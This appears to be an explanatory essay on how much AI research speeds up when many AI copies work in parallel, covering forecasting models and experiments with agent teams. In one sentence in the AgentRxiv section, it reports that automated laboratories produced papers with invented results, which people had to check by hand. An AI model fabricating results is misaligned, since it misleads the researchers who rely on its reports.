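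The forecast depends heavily on how many doublings of copies are taken to be worth as much as training a model with twice the effective computing power. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The forecast uses 2, which raises r from Epoch's 1.4 to 2.8, and later adjustments take it up to 4 and then down to 1.2. If ability gains counted for nothing beyond the gain in efficiency, the same adjustments would leave r at about 0.6, and the median forecast would change from acceleration to slowdown.

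The exchange rate also depends on λ. A lower λ means a harsher penalty, which makes a given gain in ability worth more copies. Suppose an improvement in ability makes research 1.5 times as fast. Leaving computing power aside, a laboratory would need twice as many copies to match it if λ is 0.6, 2.8 times as many if λ is 0.4, and 7.6 times as many if λ is 0.2. When the model converts the gain into copies and then applies λ to them, it gets the original factor of 1.5 back, so the crowding loss doesn't reduce the benefit of greater ability.

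Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues think the number of parallel workers is a much less natural unit than the quality of research. Critics in online discussions go further and argue that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI might make discoveries that no number of people could make in the same time. The available data come from human researchers of ordinary ability, so they are weak evidence about researchers far beyond the human range. Tadepalli's comparison between Alec Radford and a crowd of first-year students is a version of the same objection.

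The defence is that the conversion only has to hold for small differences in ability. Suppose one standard deviation of ability is worth three times as many researchers and makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and each further standard deviation has the same effect. A genius who speeds up progress tenfold then counts as more than 500 ordinary researchers. Five hundred ordinary researchers might not match the genius, but only the tenfold speed-up has to be right for the model to work. On this view, two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel: that copies can replace ability, and that extra copies stay useful without limit.

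This is a reasonable defence if most of the imaginary copies stand for greater ability. It fails if the laboratory actually runs 500 times as many copies, because nothing then offsets the assumption of unlimited usefulness. The defence also assumes that each step in ability beyond the human range is worth as much as the steps within it, which nobody has tested. The model's median values imply that ten times the effective computing power makes researchers four times as productive, but a rough check based partly on a survey of laboratory researchers gave only 2.2 times.

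### A penalty for coding but not for judgment

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* avoids the conversion by separating coding, which is the work of carrying out experiments, from research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It applies λ only to coding.

Kokotajlo describes the coding speed-up as basically the square root of the increase in parallel coding labour, which means λ = 0.5. AI tools that are as useful as having 100 times as many programmers therefore make coding 10 times as fast. Kokotajlo's settings reach that level in May 2030. The forecasters' median estimate for the start of 2026 was that AI was as useful as having 1.8 times as many software engineers, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

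The model combines this coding labour with computing power to get the rate at which a company can run experiments, then multiplies that rate by the average research taste of the company's researchers. A thousand copies with the same taste have the same average as one copy, so adding copies does not improve the choice of experiments, and λ for that part of the work is in effect zero.

Improvements in taste, however, carry no parallelization penalty. They can sustain an acceleration by themselves if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective computing power. This condition does not depend on λ, and it holds in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last.

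Averaging everyone's taste is questionable. One reader told the model's developers that the best people probably contribute more than their share, because they set directions for everyone else. The developers replied that they had meant to change the average but ran out of time. The same reader suggested that highly capable AI researchers might coordinate better than people do, which would raise λ. A developer agreed that the model should ideally have separate penalties for human and AI labour, but it currently applies the human penalty to both.

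### An explosion condition without a value for λ

Tadepalli distinguishes capability (how many research tasks AI can do) from efficiency (how few resources it needs to do them). An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, so there are two values of r. λ appears in both formulas for r, but Tadepalli never has to choose a value for it.

The reason is the cancellation described above. Under steady growth, the returns for efficiency equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and data exist for both. Tadepalli's central estimates, in logarithmic units, are 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 a year for research effort, which gives a return of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep the pace steady.

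For capability, Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Because the remaining human work delays everything else, reducing it has a large effect, and the calculated return is 3.45.

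Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The return for efficiency is lower than the return for capability in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether there is an explosion. On this analysis, better data on efficiency would help more than a better estimate of λ in predicting whether progress will accelerate.

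λ would still be needed to calculate how fast the explosion unfolds, and Tadepalli makes no such forecast. The analysis also keeps part of the conversion between quality and quantity. An AI that does a task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately at a low enough cost. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

### The dispute over 0.4

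Forecasters have little evidence to guide their choice of λ. One, who acknowledges this, now prefers a median of about 0.4 but says some evidence might support values as low as 0.2. Another, whose model is similar to the AI Futures one, puts the exponent that converts extra labour into speed between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. At those values, a hundredfold increase in coding labour would make the work between 1.6 and 4 times as fast, compared with ten times as fast at an exponent of 0.5.

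The main argument against a λ of 0.4 is a thought experiment about OpenAI. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers and engineers of average skill achieve as much as one of them working 16 times as fast. One critic finds this really implausible, and finds 0.2 even less plausible, since the lone engineer would need to be only four times as fast. The critic finds it very slightly plausible that the best person at OpenAI, sped up 16 times, could compete with the whole company, but that comparison includes a difference in ability, which λ is not supposed to measure. The critic would put 0.4 at about the 15th percentile of reasonable values.

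The same example of a thousand workers can also support a low value. Another participant suggested that a thousand research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over and lose time to coordination as well. A lone engineer working at 16 times normal speed would do 16 years of work in a year with no meetings, and would know the results of all earlier experiments before starting each new one.

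The two sides may be thinking of different kinds of work. A thousand engineers can write, test and maintain far more code than one fast engineer, and much of the work at a company like OpenAI is engineering. But a thousand people looking for the next important idea can easily spend a year on the same few candidates. The OpenAI example is therefore better evidence about engineering than about research.

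The thought experiment also covers a different range of staff sizes from the forecasts. It compares one worker with a thousand, so it tests the average λ over that range, while a forecast must estimate what the next thousandfold increase would add to a laboratory that already has a large staff. Suppose λ is 0.8 for the first hundred researchers and 0.4 after that. A thousand researchers would then be worth one researcher at 100 times normal speed, which fits the critic's intuition much better. But increasing the staff from a thousand to a million would speed up progress only 16-fold, as someone who favours 0.4 would predict.

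None of these values comes from measuring AI copies at work. Davidson chose 0.7, Davidson and Houlden chose 0.6 and the forecasters chose 0.4, guided at most by econometric estimates from research done by humans. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues say that only some of their parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, and the square root looks like one of the guesses. The data behind the forecasts are mainly growth rates of software, staff and computing power, which are evidence about r. The evidence for the size of the first jump, which depends directly on λ, is therefore much weaker than the evidence on whether progress accelerates afterwards.

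## Models in which parallel work has a ceiling

If λ is fixed above zero, the formula implies that a field can reach any speed by adding enough researchers. Suppose ten engineers take a year to double the productivity of a robot factory. At λ = 0.7, about 55 million engineers would do it in ten minutes. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the formula must fail long before that point, because each round of changes and tests takes time. This flaw mattered little when people did the research, since no factory could hire 55 million engineers, but a laboratory that runs AI copies might come much closer to such numbers.

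### Parallelization technology

In a July 2026 report and a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell adds an input called parallelization technology to the standard model. It includes whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time, coordinate them and combine the results. A simulator accurate enough to test many changes to a production line at once would count, as do Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

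Effective research input is then the raw input or the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. A simple way to write this is to put a ceiling, P, into the research production function:

growth rate of A = α · min(S, P)^λ · A^(−β)

The equation is the same as before until the number of researchers reaches the ceiling, after which adding more does not speed up progress. If λ is 0.7 and a laboratory's tools can support at most a thousand copies of an AI researcher, a million copies make progress 126 times as fast as one copy, rather than the 15,849 times they would without the ceiling.

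Real teams' returns would probably fall gradually before reaching the ceiling, as under Amdahl's law. If 5% of the work can't be divided, 19 workers get half of the maximum speedup. But Amdahl's ceiling is fixed for a given job, while P rises as tools improve.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that the supply of researchers has been the tighter limit. If so, the history of human research contains little information about P. Even a perfect estimate of λ from that history would not reveal the number of researchers at which λ stops applying.

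The factory example shows that P is finite but doesn't show how large it is. Doubling productivity in ten minutes instead of a year is a speedup of about 53,000, whereas Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for full automation was 8. A ceiling could therefore rule out a 53,000-fold speedup without affecting an 8-fold one.

### How fast the ceiling has to rise

For an intelligence explosion, the growth of the ceiling matters more than its starting level. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the number of copies rises in proportion to A. Suppose also that the ceiling rises by φ per cent for each 1% improvement in A. If φ is below 1, the copies eventually outgrow the ceiling, and from then on:

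growth rate of A ∝ A^(λφ − β)

Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- **The ceiling rises at least as fast as research inputs** (φ of 1 or more). It never holds research back for long, and progress accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1.
- **The ceiling rises more slowly than inputs but faster than technology.** An explosion still happens, but more slowly. In the simplified equation, inputs and technology rise together, so the lower limit takes a different form: the ceiling has to outpace the rising difficulty of research, which requires φ to be above 1/r.
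- **The ceiling rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth** (φ equal to 1/r). Automation can still raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

The table uses λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.4. It assumes that the copies are already at the ceiling and that the first doubling of A takes a month.

| Rise in the ceiling per 1% improvement in A | Change in pace after each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
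|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% faster | 5.8 months |
| 0.8% | 4% faster | 8.4 months |
| 0.71% | none | 10 months |
| 0.5% | 10% slower | 17 months |
| 0 | 29% slower | 75 months |

In the last two rows, the ceiling rises too slowly to allow even steady growth. The top three rows are hard to tell apart at first. A thousandfold improvement takes 5.8 months in the first row and 10 months in the third. The next takes about six weeks in the first row and another 10 months in the third. A laboratory might therefore learn which case it is in only after AI has improved enormously.

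In this model, historical estimates of r are useful mainly for ruling out explosions. If r is below 1, progress on fixed chips slows down with or without a ceiling. If r is above 1, whether progress accelerates also depends on φ. At Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, the ceiling has to rise by more than 0.83% for each 1% improvement in AI to keep progress accelerating. At an r of 2, it has to rise by more than 0.5%. Nobody has estimated φ, and Trammell notes that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, subject to the same constraints as other research.

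### Explosions that run out

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds a related limit by considering time instead of the number of researchers. The generation time is the time from one AI system to the better system it helps build. Ord shows that progress can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the generation time can't fall below a month, and each generation is twice as efficient as the last. Once generations take a month, efficiency rises 4,096-fold a year, which is fast but still exponential. If the gain per generation also keeps growing, efficiency grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. The usual power-law models exclude this case, because in them any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time.

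A changing exponent can also end an acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Trammell co-wrote, does not assume that λ and β are constant. It gives each link in the feedback loop an elasticity and multiplies the elasticities to get the strength of the loop, so the loop stops contributing if any elasticity falls to zero. In the equation with P, this happens when the copies reach a ceiling that has stopped rising, because the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers drops from λ to zero.

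Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, even without a ceiling of this kind. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For progress to accelerate by itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that a one-point rise has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents launched. The estimate relies on reported gains among AI engineers, and they think the true figure has been rising.

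### Ceilings from unautomated tasks and scarce chips

A laboratory could hit a ceiling for reasons that better coordination wouldn't fix. In Tadepalli's model, research capacity cannot exceed the total labour of humans and AI combined, and it also cannot exceed:

L / (1 − m)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers and m is the share of tasks that AI can do. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. The limit rises from sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks to several hundredfold when it can do nine-tenths. This ceiling disappears as m approaches 1, but Trammell's remains because even a fully automated laboratory has to divide and coordinate its work.

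Chips impose another ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a formula in which research needs both labour and computing power, and neither can easily replace the other. With equal weights and no change in computing power, multiplying labour by N changes the speed of progress by a factor of:

(0.5 + 0.5 · N^(−0.2))^(−5)

A thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 10 times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it about 24 times as fast. Progress never exceeds 32 times its original pace, however much labour is added, which is close to Forethought's figure of about 30. Better agent teams would raise this limit only if they got more information out of each experiment.

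### Twelve tasks and a chain of four

A small project shows where a ceiling on parallel work comes from. Suppose a laboratory wants to make its training cheaper, and has twelve tasks that each take one copy a week:

| Stage | Tasks | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test five changes, each on a tiny model | Nothing |
| 2 | Tune the best three changes on a larger model | Results of all five small tests |
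| 3 | Test the three possible pairs of tuned changes | Settings from all three larger tests |
| 4 | Train a full-size model with the best pair | Results of all three pair tests |

One copy needs twelve weeks, two need eight, three need five, and five need four. Adding more copies doesn't reduce the time further, because the longest chain of dependent tasks has four steps. The speedup therefore cannot exceed 3, the number of tasks (twelve) divided by the length of that chain (four).

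If every task took half a week, the project would take two weeks. A new tool could also shorten it by removing a dependency. If the laboratory could work out the right settings for a larger model from the tiny models, it could skip the second stage and finish in three weeks. This would be an advance in parallelization technology, although it would reduce the need for copies rather than coordinate more of them.

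Extra copies can shorten the chain only by starting experiments before the results they depend on are known. Suppose each result could lead to any of ten follow-up experiments. The laboratory has to run all ten at once to avoid waiting for one result, about a hundred to avoid waiting for two in a row, and about a million to avoid waiting for six. So a laboratory with a million times the copies and chips would get only six steps ahead, and nearly all of its experiments would be wasted.

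### Serial depth and coordination in AI research

AI research also has chains of dependent steps inside individual experiments. A training run adjusts a model's parameters many thousands of times, and each adjustment starts from the parameters the previous one produced. If a run needs 500,000 adjustments and each takes a second, it lasts almost six days. More chips allow each adjustment to use more training examples, which can reduce the number of adjustments needed, but the benefit diminishes as more chips are added.

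Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some computational problems consist of steps that each depend on earlier ones, so no amount of parallel hardware can do them all at once. Trammell argues that more computing power lets a laboratory run more streams of experiments, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each stream.

A laboratory could shorten the steps between experiments by running fewer copies that think faster. One rough estimate posted online suggests that if a laboratory lets the total output of its chips fall to a fifth, each copy can think 25 times as fast. It could then run 8,000 fast copies instead of a million slow ones. The laboratory would lose by this if all million copies were useful. But if it can coordinate only 8,000 copies, it loses nothing and cuts its thinking time by 96%, though training runs would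 take as long as before.

Parallel thinking has a ceiling because coordination also causes delays. Suppose each of a million agents writes a short report every day, and no agent can read and summarise more than ten reports in an hour. One agent then needs six levels of summaries, which take six hours, to get an overview of the work. Sending instructions back down takes more time, and agents that start new work in the meantime risk repeating each other.

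### How far shared weights and memory raise the ceiling

But AI copies with the same weights, context and logs should be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell accepts this, so he expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research. He adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing laboratories, as human researchers do. In some growth models, keeping researchers together in this way would speed up technological progress tremendously.

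A one-time improvement in the tools postpones the ceiling without removing it. Suppose it lets a laboratory use 100 times as many researchers. In the baseline of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, so the laboratory would reach the new ceiling in about 17 months. After that, progress would again depend on how quickly the tools improved.

A reader of Trammell's report gave a stronger version of the reply, arguing that AI systems might solve most of the coordination problem if they could learn continuously and pass complex internal states directly to one another instead of writing everything out in words. No one has shown that this works for large groups of researchers. Even if it did, some experiments would still have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and laboratories would gain more from shortening training runs than from adding copies.

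### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel, and proposes two ways to measure it. Both use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. The contest has a clear goal and a long series of past improvements to study. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by half about every nine months.

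Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and record how much progress each group makes. This would show the size beyond which additional agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the ceiling.

In this design, a larger team gets further and so meets harder problems, which makes the loss from parallel work look too large. Researchers could avoid this by timing how long each team takes to reach the same improvement. Suppose one agent needs 100 hours to cut training time by 10%, ten agents need 25 hours and a hundred agents need 20. The first tenfold increase in agents makes progress four times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.60. The second makes it only 1.25 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.10. Such a steep fall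 in λ would be evidence for a ceiling rather than a fixed exponent.

The experimenters would also need to vary chips and agents separately. If a hundred agents share the computing power that ten agents had, they may stop improving because they are waiting for chips, and better coordination tools would appear useless. Early results from teams of agents seem to flatten. Naam interprets them in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* as showing that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

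**Retesting past improvements.** The other method is to test whether people could have found past improvements at the same time. Researchers would add later improvements to an early version of the training program, alone and in combination. If two changes cut training time by 10% each alone and by 19% together, they work independently, and two teams could have found them simultaneously. If the second change saves 15% with the first but nothing without it, people probably had to discover the first one before the second.

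With enough of these tests, researchers could draw a diagram showing which of the contest's improvements depended on earlier ones. If the diagram contained 40 equally difficult improvements and the longest chain had ten, unlimited parallel work could have produced them at most four times as fast as one team making them one at a time. The true limit could be lower, because even an improvement that works alone may have occurred to someone only after an earlier success or an informative failure.

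Neither measurement would transfer directly to a frontier laboratory. Agents in the speedrun spend little time waiting for results because a small model trains quickly, while the largest training runs can take weeks or months. The speedrun would therefore test how many agents can coordinate their ideas better than it would test how long experiments delay them.

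## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have started to run experiments close to those Trammell proposes. They give AI agents (language models that work through a task with tools such as a code editor) a problem with a numerical score, and vary the number of agents or how they are organised. Most experiments fix the time or the budget and compare scores. λ concerns speed, so we can calculate it only from experiments that record how long groups of different sizes took to reach the same result. The few values available range from about 0.2 to slightly above 1, and the highest come from experiments with a single run or a weak baseline.

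### One automated laboratory against three

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, compared one automated laboratory with three running at once. Each laboratory was a set of agents that repeatedly read earlier papers, ran an experiment and wrote a paper about it. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to raise its accuracy on a test of 500 mathematics problems from a starting score of 70.2%. The three laboratories could read each other's papers on a shared server as soon as they appeared.

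| | One laboratory | Three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Cost | $92 | $280 |
| Time until the last paper | 50.6 hours | 64.0 hours |
| Papers needed to reach 76.2% | 23 | 7 |

Three parallel laboratories cost three times as much as one, took longer to finish and got eight more problems right out of 500. Some of that gain may be luck, because the best of three laboratories should usually beat a single one even if they share nothing. Schmidgall and Moor ran the single laboratory three more times and it averaged 77.4%, while the three parallel laboratories averaged 78.7%.

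The parallel laboratories had a much larger lead early on. If the figure of seven papers refers to each laboratory, average writing times imply that they reached 76.2% after about 9.5 hours, compared with 29 hours for the single laboratory. Dividing the logarithm of the speedup by the logarithm of the number of laboratories gives the implied λ:

λ = ln(29/9.5) / ln 3 ≈ 1.0

That would mean no loss at all, but it describes one milestone in one run, and one lucky paper could change it a lot.

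In another of their tests, which measured how much the work depended on earlier results, a single laboratory couldn't read its own previous papers. Its accuracy improved little after about the tenth paper and stopped at 73.8%. Forty papers written this way are roughly what forty isolated laboratories would produce at the same time, and they achieved less than half the gain of forty papers that built on earlier ones.

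Human checking also remained a bottleneck. Some papers contained invented results, so Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output behind the accuracies by hand, and three laboratories produce three times as many papers to check.

### Why a shared log did not prevent repeated work

The three laboratories sometimes tested similar ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how this can happen even when agents share everything they finish. It examines a run of CORAL, a system in which several agents choose their own experiments and share notes and results. In this run, four agents were rewriting libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language.

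One agent, A, made the program reject a type of invalid name, which raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. Another agent, B, read the log and started from A's version. Both then independently made the program reject duplicate attributes. A submitted first and scored 8.74. Two minutes later, B submitted nearly identical code, including a helper function with the same name, and also scored 8.74.

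The log couldn't prevent this because it listed only finished attempts. B had read it at the start of its session, before A submitted, and didn't check again. Both agents noticed the overlap afterwards, then chose the same next feature. B posted a note to claim it, but A had last checked the notes before B posted. They both built the feature and tied again, at 9.79. Within 13 minutes, two of their four submissions had added nothing to the best score.

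This problem should get worse with more agents. If each agent takes ten minutes to finish a change, and nobody can see what it is working on until then, an agent choosing a task is unaware of about three other changes in progress when there are four agents, and about 999 when there are a thousand. Agents could avoid some of the overlap by reserving tasks in a system that won't let two agents claim the same one, since this doesn't rely on everyone rereading the notes.

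The log did help in another CORAL run. An agent searched old notes and found a feature that the leading program lacked. Restoring it raised the score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two other agents then restored the same feature, with no further gain.

Repeating work can help check results, and B filed its first duplicate as an independent confirmation. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a research competition that would pay agents to reproduce each other's results, but also warns that many uncoordinated agents could multiply redundant work. Confirmation added little for libexpat, because an automatic test had already scored A's version.

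### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested whether the benefit of a team depends on the task. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The teams differed in whether members could talk to each other and whether a coordinator directed them. The table gives the change in average success rate compared with a single agent.

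| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object, in that order. A team assigned recipe lookup, inventory checks and crafting to separate agents, although only crafting needed its own agent, and then spent much of its budget on messages.

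Kim and colleagues also gave each task a complexity score, meant to capture how much its steps depend on each other. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and Minecraft planning 0.42, so the score doesn't explain why teams did so well on the first and so badly on the second. The explanation that financial analysis is easier to divide among agents comes from reading records of what the agents did. It is plausible, but nobody could have used the complexity scores to predict the difference in results.

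These results don't give a value of λ, because the experiment measured accuracy rather than time. They also exaggerate the harm from adding agents, because Kim and colleagues kept the total budget the same, so each agent in a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. A laboratory that adds copies usually adds computing power to run them, and could leave the extra copies idle if a task can't be divided. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which tasks can be divided among agents than about how much is lost when they work in parallel.

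*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) tests agents that build whole programs and finds that parallel helpers multiply the cost several times but raise the final score only slightly. Part of the gain seems to come from things a single agent could also do, such as checking its program for longer or restarting with an empty conversation.

### Up to a hundred agents on one problem

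Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, described in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They used 12 automatically scored tasks, including writing fast programs for graphics chips and completing formal mathematical proofs. Each agent ran the same fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, usually for 12 hours. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams whose members could post notes and code on a forum. In every case, only the best solution counted.

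| Task | Best of 10 separate agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of 10 teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Mathematical proofs | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| A graphics-chip program | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Tracing groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Choosing data to label | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |

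On the network task, one team of ten did about as well as 50 to 100 agents working separately. The value of an extra agent therefore depends heavily on how the agents work together. An exponent measured with separate agents would be a poor guide to a laboratory that shares its results well.

Separate agents help only because one of them may do unusually well. If their scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N scores is approximately:

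μ + σ · √(2 ln N)

The expected best result grows very slowly with the number of agents. More exactly, the best of ten agents is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it, so going from ten agents to a hundred adds less than going from one to ten. In the experiment, 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 agents achieved. Teams did better largely because sharing raised the average, and having several separate teams still gave several chances of a very good result.

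On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100 agents, it scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. They ran the largest teams only once or twice on each task, and the forum's list of posts didn't show those teams the full history, which may have lowered their scores. The agents' messages suggest that copying was another reason. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good solutions quickly, but it can also leave a hundred agents improving the same one.

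This resembles the ceiling on useful parallel work in Trammell's model, except that extra agents here made the results worse instead of adding nothing. The same hundred agents did better when they couldn't all read each other's posts.

### Agents that train language models

Two experiments use tasks similar to the NanoGPT speedrun, and their results differ. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents tried to make a small language model predict text as well as possible by modifying its training program and testing each change in a five-minute run on one chip. The agents formed three teams, which worked on the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer. *AutoScientists* credits their gains over a single agent to this parallel search. But one of the seven improvements it lists appears to be a new measurement of the starting program, made to account for noise.

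*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four parallel agents with one on four tasks. The four agents did better on three tasks, with a 21% gain on a programming-contest problem, but no better on the language-model task. Progress still flattened when agents could communicate. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of *AutoScientists*, because that comparison changed the organisation of the work as well as the number of agents. They suggest that adding agents without reorganising them can achieve very little on this kind of research.

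The benefit of parallel work is clearer in one robotics study, *ENPIRE* (2026), in which each agent had its own physical robot and tested its own idea. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way to do a task. Each new agent came with the equipment for its own experiments, unlike extra copies that share a fixed stock of chips.

### Values of λ from elapsed time

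The best data for estimating λ come from a system that Zhang and colleagues built. An agent called the Advisor reads a summary of all results and assigns an experiment to each of several Workers. Workers start every trial with a new conversation. The task was to speed up a program that Anthropic had published as a take-home assignment, and the score was the number of processor cycles the program needed. Every group had a total budget of a billion tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

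| Workers | Hours | Final cycles (fewer is better) | Speedup | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1,109 | 1.0 | – |
| 3 | 39.0 | 1,112 | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 1,113 | 5.4 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 1,107 | 6.6 | 0.70 |

The final results differ so little that variation between runs could explain the gaps. Most of the loss appears in the last step, from seven Workers to 15, which made the work only 1.24 times as fast and implies a λ of about 0.28 for that step. The Advisor plans in rounds, so faster Workers may have waited for slower ones, but the data aren't enough to identify the cause.

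Even 0.70 may be too high, because the table records when each budget ran out rather than when the program stopped improving. One Worker had reduced the program to 1,151 cycles after 27.5 hours. Fifteen Workers were still at 1,325 cycles after 4.3 hours and had reached 1,107 by 14.8 hours, so they passed 1,151 between those times. If the single Worker first reached 1,151 cycles at 27.5 hours, the speedup was between 1.9 and 6.4, and λ was between about 0.2 and 0.7.

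Fifteen Workers also cut the average time on four large programming tasks from 62.1 hours to 8.5. That would give a λ of 0.73, but the groups didn't produce equally good programs. With 15 Workers, the score for translating a program from Dart to Haskell rose from 14.8 to 38.1, while the score for a Lua compiler fell from 97.3 to 89.6. Most of these figures come from one run each, so neither change is strong evidence about the effect of group size.

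The same calculation can give a value above 1. On the network task, Wang and colleagues found that a single agent scored an average of 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6 after six hours. Two agents therefore passed the single agent's 12-hour score in less than half the time.

This doesn't show that agents gain from crowding, because the single agent had almost stopped improving and nearly any second attempt would look good in comparison. λ compares a group with one researcher who works many times as fast, and an agent that gets stuck after six hours is a poor approximation of that researcher. A better baseline would let the single agent restart in a fresh conversation, as Zhang and colleagues' Workers do.

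None of these values covers a whole research field. The tasks had clear scores and automatic tests, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. The groups were also small. Extrapolating from 15 Workers to a million, almost 70,000 times as many, would require λ to stay constant, but it already seemed to decrease as groups grew from seven to 15.

### Why identical copies add less than varied researchers

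Copying a lab's best researcher avoids the drop in talent that comes with rapid hiring, and the copies could study different subjects and develop new ideas. But they would keep the same blind spots, and a company staffed entirely by these copies would have nobody to challenge them.

The formula for the best of N scores lets us estimate how much this could matter. Suppose results vary among researchers with a standard deviation of σ, and a share ρ of that variance comes from things all copies have in common, such as their training. Only the remaining variation gives extra copies a chance to do better, so the expected best result is about:

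μ + σ · √(1 − ρ) · √(2 ln N)

At ρ = 0.5, a hundred copies would be expected to produce the same best result as about 16 independent researchers. At ρ = 0.75, they match about six, and a million copies match only about 80. For very large N, the equivalent number of independent researchers approaches N^(1−ρ) on a logarithmic scale. The similarity of copies therefore acts like an additional λ, which would be 0.25 at ρ = 0.75. These figures apply to a search for one best solution. Copies that each carry out a different part of a known plan would lose much less.

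Nobody has measured ρ for AI research, but several results suggest that models often repeat themselves. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates. This corresponds to an average exponent of 0.64, and by the end the model was producing almost no new ideas. The count depends on how similar two ideas must be to be treated as duplicates, and newer models may produce more varied ideas.

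Using models from different companies may not add much variety to agents' ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models, and most compared time to either a river or a weaver. Research problems give more feedback than a request for a metaphor, so agents that start with the same idea may still move on to different ones once experiments begin to fail.

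The libexpat task gives more direct evidence about research. Zhang and colleagues had the Advisor propose different tasks to three Workers but withheld the proposals, so each Worker chose for itself. In each of three runs, they recorded a round in which all three Workers added the same feature to the same starting code. In those rounds, three Workers explored no more than one would have, which amounts to a λ of zero. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such duplication happens.

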